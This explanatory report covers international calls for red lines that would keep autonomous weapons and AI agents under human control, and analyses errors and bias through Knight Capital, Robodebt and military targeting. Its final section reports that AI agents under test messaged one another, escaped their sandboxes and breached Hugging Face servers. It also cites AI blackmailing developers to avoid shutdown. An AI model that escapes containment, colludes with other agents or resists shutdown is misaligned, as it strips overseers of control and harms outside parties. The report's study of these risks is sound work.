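# International Rules to Keep Autonomous AI Systems Under Human Control

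## The call for international rules and the argument behind it

Scientists, United Nations officials, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments have asked states to agree on rules that would keep autonomous AI systems under human control. The rules would cover both weapons that find and attack targets on their own and the general-purpose AI models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build. In both fields, supporters want states to ban some uses or behaviours of AI outright. Diplomats and campaigners call these bans red lines. Supporters also want rules for whatever stays legal, so that a responsible person can understand what a system is doing, interrupt it and answer for the result. Some of them want an independent body to check compliance.

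The call for international rules and the argument behind it are spread across several documents, some written by computer scientists and others by the heads of international organisations. Their deadlines differ, and signing one does not mean endorsing the others.

### The systems in question

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* gives the anti-missile systems on some warships as an example already in service. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that an autonomous weapon need not use AI, and that a drone is not autonomous if a remote pilot aims and fires it. The difficulty is that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where,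 because it attacks when its sensors pick up something that fits a stored description of a target.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. On its own, such a model only produces text or other output. When it is connected to tools such as a web browser and a programming environment, it becomes an AI agent, which can pursue a task over many steps and change things in the world. An agent that runs for hours without anyone approving each step is an autonomous system in the same sense as the ship's anti-missile gun.

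Much of the worry about control comes from how developers make these models. When programmers write software by hand, they write each rule, so if the program goes wrong, someone can usually find the faulty line and correct it. Developers of a trained model instead write a learning procedure, which works through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Nobody wrote the resulting rules, and nobody can simply read them off the numbers. Tests show how the model behaved on the inputs someone thought to try, but they don't establish how it will behave on others.

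### Four calls

The oldest of the four main calls concerns weapons. In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, asked states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons and to finish by 2026. In ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, they asked for bans on machines that can take lives without human involvement and on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. For all other autonomous weapons they wanted limits on where, when and for how long armies use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force, as well as a person able to supervise the weapons and switch them off. Their example of unacceptable unpredictability was weapons controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Machine learning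 does differ from hand-written software, but the description is loose, since training sets numbers and writes no code, and most models stop changing once training ends.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026 in a text that the ICRC also published. They wrote that states were now "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously. They asked for negotiations to begin at once, this time without giving a date for finishing them, and pointed to a conference in Geneva that November as the clearest path.

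Computer scientists made the second call through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading researchers from China and the West. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started the series in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and others signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) after a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 (Silicon UK, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, 2024). They proposed five red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. To enforce the lines, they asked governments to immediately register all models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability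 or compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model). A country's access to global markets would depend on its rules passing an international audit.

The group met again in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024 to work out enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for an international body in which national safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting and contingency plans. Developers whose models exceed a set level of capability would have to present a safety case before release, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community the design is safe. The participants also wanted independent research into ways for states to verify the safety claims of developers, and eventually of each other. In the longer term, they wanted states to prevent anyone from developing models that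 could pose global catastrophic risks. Neither IDAIS statement sets a deadline for an agreement.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and to make sure that the lines are operational and robustly enforced. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. More than 200 people signed at the launch, including 10 Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported. By mid-2026 the organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, counted over 300 prominent individuals and more than 90 organisations as signatories. The signatories did not commit to any particular list of red lines. The organisers offer examples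 and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign, but most of the drafting remains to be done.

The most recent of the four calls came from Volker Türk (2026), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. In *HRC63*, his speech at the opening of the Human Rights Council's 63rd session on 7 September, he asked for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety and security of AI. He said that, at a minimum, the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should agree on red lines, with independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. His call addressed far fewer states than the other three, set no deadline and did not specify a treaty. He considers AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns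 how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, took the escape example to refer partly to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into another company's servers.

### What states could agree, and what they have agreed

Advocates of international rules propose different forms. A binding treaty, such as the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), creates legal duties for the states that join it. The CCW's protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be added to them. The Council of Europe also opened a binding Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, with general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

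A political declaration records what governments intend but creates no legal duty. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, for instance, 27 governments and the European Union agreed to identify shared thresholds of unacceptable risk, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Declarations are quicker to produce than treaties, but the states that matter most can still decline to join. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of more than 80 participating countries endorsed a non-binding text on military AI, and the United States and China did not, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*.

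A technical standard specifies how to measure or do something, such as which tests a model must undergo or what an incident report must contain. It is not binding until a law, contract or treaty refers to it. For example, a treaty might forbid AI systems that can replicate themselves without authorisation, and a standard would then specify how to test whether a model can do so.

By 25 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, states had not produced the agreement that the Global Call wanted. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) had found none in September, and what governments have signed since falls short of one. On 21 September the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed. It asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members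 to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. The text is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) found none of the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories. In Paris on 9 November several governments and seven companies backed independent evaluations and better incident reporting, but the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres was still asking states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", in the wording of Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

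The organisers of the Global Call had also described a more modest outcome for 2026. Either the General Assembly would take up a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would launch treaty negotiations through a joint ministerial statement. The leaders' September call comes closest to this outcome, but it launches no negotiations. In November, a General Assembly committee passed a Russian-sponsored draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, and the draft goes to the full Assembly in December. But according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the text covers access to the technology, monopolies and human rights, and expressly excludes military uses.

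States have also missed the 2026 date for a weapons treaty. At the Geneva conference, which closed on 21 November, the CCW's members gave a group of experts two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. A month earlier, in another General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations.

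### The argument in five premises

None of the four calls lays out a complete argument, and none uses exactly the words below. Put side by side, though, they rest on much the same reasoning:

1. Errors and biases can put the behaviour of an autonomous system outside human control.
2. The result could be catastrophic.
3. Human supervision, as people now practise it, will not reliably prevent this.
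4. National rules and existing law are not enough.
5. States can write workable international rules and verify that others keep them.

The conclusion is that states should agree on such rules. Premises 1 and 2 describe a danger, and premises 3 and 4 rule out less demanding remedies. Premise 5 is as important as the others, because if it were false, states would face a serious problem that no treaty would help solve.

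In premise 1, an error is any departure of a system's output or action from what its designers or operators intended. A bias is an error that goes in the same direction each time, so repetition or averaging does not remove it. Human rights groups worry, for example, that an AI-driven weapon might fail to recognise a surrendering soldier. A second look will usually catch the mistake if the weapon fails at random, but it will not help if the weapon fails with every soldier who surrenders lying down. Behaviour is out of control when the responsible people did not authorise it and cannot stop or correct it in time, so an error that an operator halts at once does not qualify. The signatories write more about unpredictable and deceptive systems than about bias. They also fear deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist asking a model for help with a biological weapon. Premise 1 does not cover this,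 because the system does what its user intends.

"Catastrophic" means different things to different people. The IDAIS scientists meant outcomes that would harm all of humanity, and Türk shares the concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote about civilian deaths, and about governments going to war more readily and escalating by accident because autonomous weapons make fighting look less risky. They also hold that letting a machine target people crosses a moral line, even if the weapon is perfectly accurate. This objection does not depend on premise 2, so their case for a weapons treaty could survive even if the argument above failed.

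The scientists in Venice gave two reasons for premise 3. Testing gives too coarse a picture of an advanced model to guarantee safety, and testing before release cannot show what will happen when many AI systems interact with one another and with their users afterwards. There was little research that might improve this when they wrote. In May 2024, announcing a separate appeal by leading AI experts, the University of Oxford (2024) said that an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were on safety.

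The case for premise 4 differs between autonomous weapons and general-purpose AI. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to limit civilian harm, whether or not their weapons are autonomous. Guterres and Spoljaric argued that a specific agreement is necessary because states can still disagree about how these general rules apply to a machine that picks its own targets. Russia and the United States have replied that existing law suffices. For general-purpose AI, the argument concerns borders and competition. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes a race to the bottom in which countries and companies competing for leadership put speed before safety unless the same minimum rules apply to all of them. More than 1,200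 employees of leading AI companies made a similar argument in a 2026 statement asking the US government to back an international effort to make the pace of automated AI development controllable. They reasoned that no company or country can slow down alone, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

In support of premise 5, the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons, which rivals concluded during the Cold War, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. How closely AI resembles those cases depends partly on whether anyone can define a red line precisely enough to test for it. Self-replication looks possible to define because it consists of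 identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder, because an agent that gathers extra computing resources to finish a harmless task might or might not count. *AI governance through global red lines* concedes that, even with a good definition, developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within the line. It proposes setting the requirement anyway, as nuclear regulators do when they demand a very low probability of failure from an operator who may not yet know how to design such a plant. A developer who could not meet the requirement would have to redesign the system.

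## Errors and biases in autonomous systems

Premise 1 is that errors and biases can put an autonomous system outside human control. How plausible this is depends a good deal on where the error comes from. A programmer may be able to fix a faulty line of code in an afternoon, but such a fix will not help if the owners gave the system the wrong goal.

### Where errors come from

A software fault is a mistake in the program itself. If one part of a drone's navigation software reports height in feet and another part reads the number as metres, the drone will fly at the wrong height, even though nobody intended it to. A fault like this can remain in a program for years before an unusual combination of circumstances triggers it, but it is usually simple to fix once someone finds it.

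A program can also run exactly as written but pursue a badly stated objective. Developers can rarely specify everything they want, so they have the system maximise a measurable substitute, called a proxy. A video site that wants satisfied viewers might train its recommendation system to maximise viewing time. The system may favour videos that people find hard to stop watching and later regret. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls this proxy gaming and counts it among the ways people could lose control of AI. The mismatch may do little harm while the system is weak, since viewing time and satisfaction usually go together, but it matters more as the system gets better at finding ways to increase viewing time without satisfying viewers.

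Trained models can also fail on input unlike their training data. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system that detects civilians near a military target. If few people in the training data use wheelchairs, the system may fail to detect wheelchair users. The developers would have to notice the gap, collect more examples and retrain the model, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

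People can also set up a well-designed system incorrectly. An operator might enter the wrong boundaries for the area in which a weapon may search for targets, or a technician might forget to update one of eight servers.

### Misuse and misalignment

Premise 1 leaves deliberate misuse aside. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the large-scale risks of AI by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. Whether they acted deliberately matters a great deal for policy, because the threat of prison may deter a criminal but won't help an honest engineer find a mistake she doesn't know she has made.

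A system is misaligned when it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. This is also an error, since the system departs from what its designers wanted, and a badly stated objective is one possible cause. Unlike the other errors, misalignment gets worse as the system becomes more capable. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its camera failed to detect it, which a better camera would fix. But if the robot detected the vase and drove through it anyway because its objective mentions only dust, a better camera would not help, and a stronger motor would break more vases.

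In practice, errors and misuse can overlap. An attacker can cause an error in somebody else's system, for instance by painting a pattern on a lorry that makes an image recogniser classify it as a tank. The attacker is misusing the system, but the operator faces an error like any other, and only the operator can fix it.

When systems from different companies interact, there may also be no single intention for them to depart from. Critch and Russell give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. Each program may have done roughly what its owner wanted. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards, but nobody had been responsible for how the programs behaved together.

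A drone strike in Ukraine in July 2026 is harder to classify. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), Russian operators had selected "a target category, not a victim", programming the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew there without a link to any operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Missing the tanks was an error, but calling the deaths an error ignores that anyone who sends an unsupervised explosive at a petrol station accepts some chance of killing bystanders.

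### Three meanings of bias

People use "bias" broadly to mean an error that tends in one direction, but they also use it in three narrower senses, and arguments about AI often shift from one sense to another.

In statistics, a bias is an average error that differs from zero, however much or little the individual errors vary. For example, a rangefinder is biased if its readings are five metres too long on average, and unbiased if they average out to the true distance.

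In debates about fairness, a biased system is one that serves some groups of people worse than others. Bruun and Bo call a system biased when it systemically and unfairly favors or disfavors certain people. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's institute for disarmament research, cites popular facial recognition products that fail to detect some faces because of the person's gender or race.

Bias can also mean a consistent tendency to favor one kind of choice in decisions that have no agreed right answer. An adviser who recommends the tougher response in crisis after crisis has this kind of bias, and a language model in a war game might have it too. To call it an error, someone has to say what the people responsible for the decisions would have chosen if they had thought them through.

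A system can be biased against a group even when its errors average to zero. Suppose a threat detector scores people from one region five points too high and people from another region five points too low. If equal numbers come from each region, a statistician who looked only at the average error would find no bias, but everyone in the first region would face a higher risk of attack. The rangefinder is biased on average but not between groups, because it is wrong by the same amount for everyone.

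UNIDIR traces bias to faulty or unrepresentative data, to learning procedures that introduce or exaggerate a pattern, and to developers and operators who build in their own assumptions or overlook existing ones. Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divide the sources of bias into society, the system's development and its use. Use is a separate source because a system that works equally well for everyone in the province where its developers tested it can work badly for some people in the next province.

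### Why repetition does not remove a bias

Statisticians separate bias from random scatter with a short formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value. The bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value. The variance measures how widely estimates scatter around their average, and its square root is the standard deviation. The mean squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias. To see why, note that each error is the sum of two differences, one between the estimate and the average estimate, and one between the average estimate and the true value. Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the estimates' deviations from their own average cancel out.

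If each estimate has a random spread of 10 and a bias of 5, the mean squared error of a single estimate is 25 + 100 = 125. The typical error is about 11, mostly from the random spread. Averaging 100 independent estimates divides the spread by the square root of 100, from 10 to 1, but leaves the bias at 5. The mean squared error falls to 25 + 1 = 26 and the typical error to about 5.1, nearly all of it bias. With 10,000 estimates, the spread would fall to 0.1, but the typical error would still be about 5. Averages of that many estimates would agree closely with one another, which could easily lead someone to trust them more than their accuracy justifies.

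The calculation assumes that the scatter in each estimate is independent of the scatter in the others. Copies of a single AI model break this assumption because they contain the same numbers and produce the same or nearly the same output from the same input. If the random parts of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ (0 for independent estimates, 1 for identical ones), the variance of the average of n estimates is the original variance multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 estimates has a spread of about 7.1 instead of 1, and adding more copies would barely reduce it.

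Asking a second copy of a model to check the first gives little protection, because both copies tend to make the same mistakes. Human case officers also make mistakes, and some of them share a prejudice, but they differ in training, experience and mood, so a person whom one officer treats wrongly may still get a fair decision from another. If a government replaces a hundred officers with a hundred copies of one model, every copy will misjudge the same people. Models from different companies may also share mistakes if they learned from similar data, though how often they would fail at the same time is a separate question.

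### What makes a bias extreme

"Extreme bias" is not a standard term, but it can be defined as a bias large enough to decide outcomes in a high-stakes task. Whether a bias decides an outcome depends on its size and on how close the score is to the cut-off that triggers an action. A bias of 5 points can change the outcome for someone 3 points from the cut-off, but not for someone 40 points away. A small bias can therefore do more damage than a large one if many cases lie close to the cut-off.

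The stakes of each decision, the number of decisions and the difficulty of noticing the problem count as well. A rough way to put them together is:

harm = decisions made before anyone stops the system × share that the bias makes wrong × average harm of a wrong decision

An official who handles 2,000 cases a year and gets one in a thousand wrong because of a bias will wrong two people a year. A program with the same bias that handles 10 million cases will wrong 10,000. Biases that are hard to notice do more damage because they affect more decisions, so one that stays hidden for five years does five times the damage of one stopped after a year. In a weapon, each wrong decision can do so much harm that a handful may be enough to cause serious damage.

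### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital lost control of the program that sent its share orders to the exchanges. Knight was a US brokerage that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The program, a router, split large orders into smaller ones. It still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the old code. If switched on after that, it would have kept placing orders indefinitely. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the old code and reused its on-off setting. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers.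 Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When trading opened, the seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran the old code. It kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in one direction and $3.15 billion in the other, and lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

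Knight had several chances to stop the failure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Senior employees saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool could not block orders and fell behind when volume was high. The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old code as well.

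Each wrong trade was small, but the number of decisions made the bias extreme. The SEC wrote that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The incident also fits the definition of out-of-control behaviour, since nobody at Knight had authorised the trades and nobody stopped them in time. Yet the router contained no AI, and in principle someone could easily have stopped it by disconnecting it from the market. The staff had no instructions on when to do so, and they spent 45 minutes looking for the cause while the program kept trading.

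### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to find and recover social security overpayments. These payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods. The software spread the tax-office figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. The person had to explain any difference. If they didn't do so adequately, the government recorded a debt and took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

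The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that this method was unreliable for anyone with casual or intermittent work. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half. The year's income is A$26,000. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing and correctly said so. It also understates income in the 13 working fortnights, but the person claimed no benefits then, so for people like this the errors don't cancel out and the calculation wrongly suggests a debt.

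The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australian Prime Minister Albanese spoke of more than 500,000 victims. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, more than the debts it had claimed. In June 2026, Justice Beach referred in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt.

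By the measures above, the bias was large for people with uneven earnings and close to zero for those with a steady wage. The system made many decisions, partly because humans were largely no longer involved. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, which found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during one phase. The software was otherwise quite primitive. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission described a rigid set of business rules.

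Under Robodebt, a single recipient could hardly tell that the method was at fault, and many were in no position to challenge it, but outsiders spotted the problem early. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. A tribunal also repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt. The government continued the scheme for almost three more years, even though it had legal advice that the method was unlawful.

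Whether this was an error is open to dispute. The software did what its designers specified, but the specification was wrong. In 2021 the judge who approved the first settlement found little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then found new evidence. The 2026 settlement added A$475 million in compensation and covered a new claim of misfeasance in public office. Justice Beach wrote that the people who devised and promoted the scheme had acted "in contumelious disregard of individual rights". If he is right, the later years of Robodebt look more like misuse than error.

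Robodebt was also not out of control in the sense of premise 1, because ministers had authorised it and could have ended it at any time. It is better evidence for a different worry, that a biased system can harm hundreds of thousands of people even when those in charge have full power to stop it.

### Target recognition

Bruun and Bo describe two ways bias in military AI could kill civilians. The system may mistake them for a threat, or it may fail to detect them, so that commanders underestimate how many people an attack would harm. The wheelchair users in the earlier example could go undetected.

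Autonomous systems are most likely to mistake people for threats when the enemy wears no uniform, because developers then have to describe fighters by behaviour and circumstances, and the description will fit other people too. Bruun and Bo mention a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers also use them heavily. Consider a hypothetical district with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, where 80 of the fighters and 2,000 of the civilians use prepaid cards. The rule would flag four fifths of the fighters, but 96 per cent of the 2,080 people it flagged would be civilians. Adding more sensors would not help, because the sensors already detect the cards correctly and the error is in the assumption that card users are fighters.

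Armies made assumptions like this long before they had AI. SIPRI (2024) cites studies of drone campaigns in which attackers assumed that men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets. Software can apply such an assumption to far more people per day and leaves less time to question it. If the software only recommends targets, a person must still act on a biased recommendation before it causes harm, but an autonomous weapon acts without that step.

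A human check helps only if it tests for the errors the system makes. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, given at a UN event in October 2025, the disarmament campaigner Acheson (2025) relayed press reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. According to these reports, personnel checked only that the person Lavender had marked was male. If the reports are accurate, the check would have caught a woman marked by mistake but not any misidentified men.

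There is much less evidence about errors and bias in military targeting software than about Knight Capital or Robodebt. Courts and regulators examined those two cases in detail, but armies rarely publish how their targeting software performs. Bruun and Bo's findings come from expert interviews and a workshop, and their examples are hypothetical. UNIDIR's *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021) noted that evidence of bias is easy to find in civilian AI but that there was less research on military uses, and the institute repeated the point three years later. A model that misses some faces in an airport will probably miss some on a battlefield, but it is not publicly known how often such recognition errors have killed people. The three deaths in Ukraine are not clear evidence of them, because a drone that fails to clear a building may still have recognised its target correctly.

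### What testing before deployment can find

A test compares what a system does with what somebody decided in advance it should do. Testing works well for many software faults, and the SEC thought that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter at Knight. But the new code would probably have passed a test in 2012, since it worked on all seven servers that received it. The fault arose during installation. Robodebt's software would also have passed a test of whether it divided incomes correctly. To find the problem there, someone had to ask whether dividing incomes made sense.

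Trained models are difficult to test largely because developers need so many test cases. If a target-recognition system passes n independent tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the system misidentifies fewer than one in a thousand members of some group, developers therefore need about 3,000 flawless tests on members of that group. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the population and developers pick test cases at random, they need about 300,000 cases altogether. Even then, a system that makes a million decisions about the group could make up to a thousand mistakes.

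A system can also score well overall but perform very badly on a small group. If it misses half the members of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the test cases, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. Developers can catch this by testing each group separately, provided that they think of the group. Bruun and Bo list disability, age, class, language and culture among the characteristics that may matter, and combining these produces many more groups to test. Conditions in war also change after the test. People flee, wear different clothes and travel at different hours, and an enemy who learns what a system detects will try to look like something else.

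SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in August 2025, concludes that testing and representative data reduce the harm from bias but cannot remove bias entirely. Bruun and Bo, who wrote about the same findings, call its complete removal nearly impossible. They also point out that data that represents a local population well has to come from that population, so an army that wants a less biased system may need to put more civilians under surveillance. These are expert judgements that don't include an estimate of the share of faults a competent test programme would find, and public figures on that are scarce.

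Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes the AI that guided the drone in Ukraine in 2026 as experimental, which suggests that testing may matter little when an army at war wants a weapon quickly. General-purpose AI is also hard to test because users can ask a model for almost anything, so no list of test cases comes close to covering the requests it will get. Tests can also go wrong, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of one in July 2026.

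### Are these just ordinary engineering defects?

One can accept all of this and still see no need for special rules, because a biased AI system can be treated like any other faulty product. Bridges, aircraft and medicines have defects too. Engineers test for them, courts make the responsible people pay, and the next version is safer.

Knight Capital supports the objection. The causes were mundane, and so were the remedies the SEC named: a second technician to check the installation, a control that compared orders leaving the router with orders entering it, and a limit that would halt trading automatically. Knight bore the loss itself, and the SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million penalty and an independent review of the firm's controls. None of this required a treaty. Knight is also famous because its controls failed, while firms whose controls stopped a similar fault in the first second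 did not make the news.

Bias can be corrected faster in AI systems than in people. If developers find a repair that works, they can install it in every copy of a model the same day, while a prejudice shared by a thousand officials may take a generation to disappear. The fair comparison is therefore with the human decisions that a system replaces, and some biased systems will still be less biased than the officials or soldiers who did the work before.

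But the Knight case also shows how liability and correction can fail. The SEC's rule on such controls had been in force for more than a year. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it, and the chief executive had signed a certificate that he believed confirmed this. Few firms have had a stronger financial reason to get these controls right. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send out wrong orders.

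Correcting a system after it causes harm requires someone to notice the harm, trace it to the system, and have the power and the will to change the system. Correction works best when the harm is reversible. Trading losses meet these conditions fairly well. In the Robodebt case, the will to change the system was missing for years. The courts eventually ordered large payments, but the second settlement came almost eleven years after the scheme began and could not help those who had died.

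Weapons are the hardest case for the objection because money cannot reverse a death and mistakes may go unrecorded. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when jamming has cut a drone's radio link, it can be impossible to establish afterwards what the drone detected or attacked. Developers then can't learn much from a mistake, and the victims' families would find it difficult to prove who was at fault. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that a commander who could not foresee the deaths is unlikely to be prosecuted, because international criminal law requires intent. Others reply that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does. This may well be the better reading of the law, but it doesn't give anyone a way to correct the weapon in flight.

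Bruun and Bo argue that if users cannot check a weapon's output once it is active, armies should limit its use before launch to situations where a bias is unlikely to hurt anyone, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. The weapon may still be biased, and engineers may never find the bias, but no civilians would be within reach if it caused an error.

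## Behaviour outside human control

An error becomes a control problem only if the responsible people fail to catch it. Under the definition in premise 1, whether behaviour is out of control depends on whether anyone authorised it, whether anyone noticed it in time, and whether people could stop it and undo its effects. By this definition, Knight Capital's router was out of control but Robodebt was not.

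The answers also show how serious a case is. In the mildest cases, an agent goes beyond its task, but people keep control because someone stops it before it affects anybody. For example, a user who has asked an agent to tidy one folder might see it start deleting files in another and cancel the command. People lose control for a time if they notice too late to prevent harm but can still shut the system down and repair most of the damage. It is worse if they can shut the system down but cannot repair the damage, for example because somebody has died. In the worst cases, nobody can shut the system down.

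The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" only for the worst case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. None of the incidents below meets that definition. The broader definition used here also covers failures that people later corrected, which are easier to study because some have already happened.

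Authorisation is harder to judge for an AI agent than for Knight's router, because people give an agent a goal and leave most of the steps to it. In the incidents below, the goal was to break into a computer. To learn which safeguards new models need, developers and governments test whether the models can do this, and they switch off some existing safeguards to measure a model's full ability. The agents therefore had permission to attack something, but they attacked the wrong targets.

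### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a specified software weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. Instead, agents left one another messages on a shared internal service, then used it to reach the internet.

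Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the message board. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the attackers ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some internal data, including four private code repositories.

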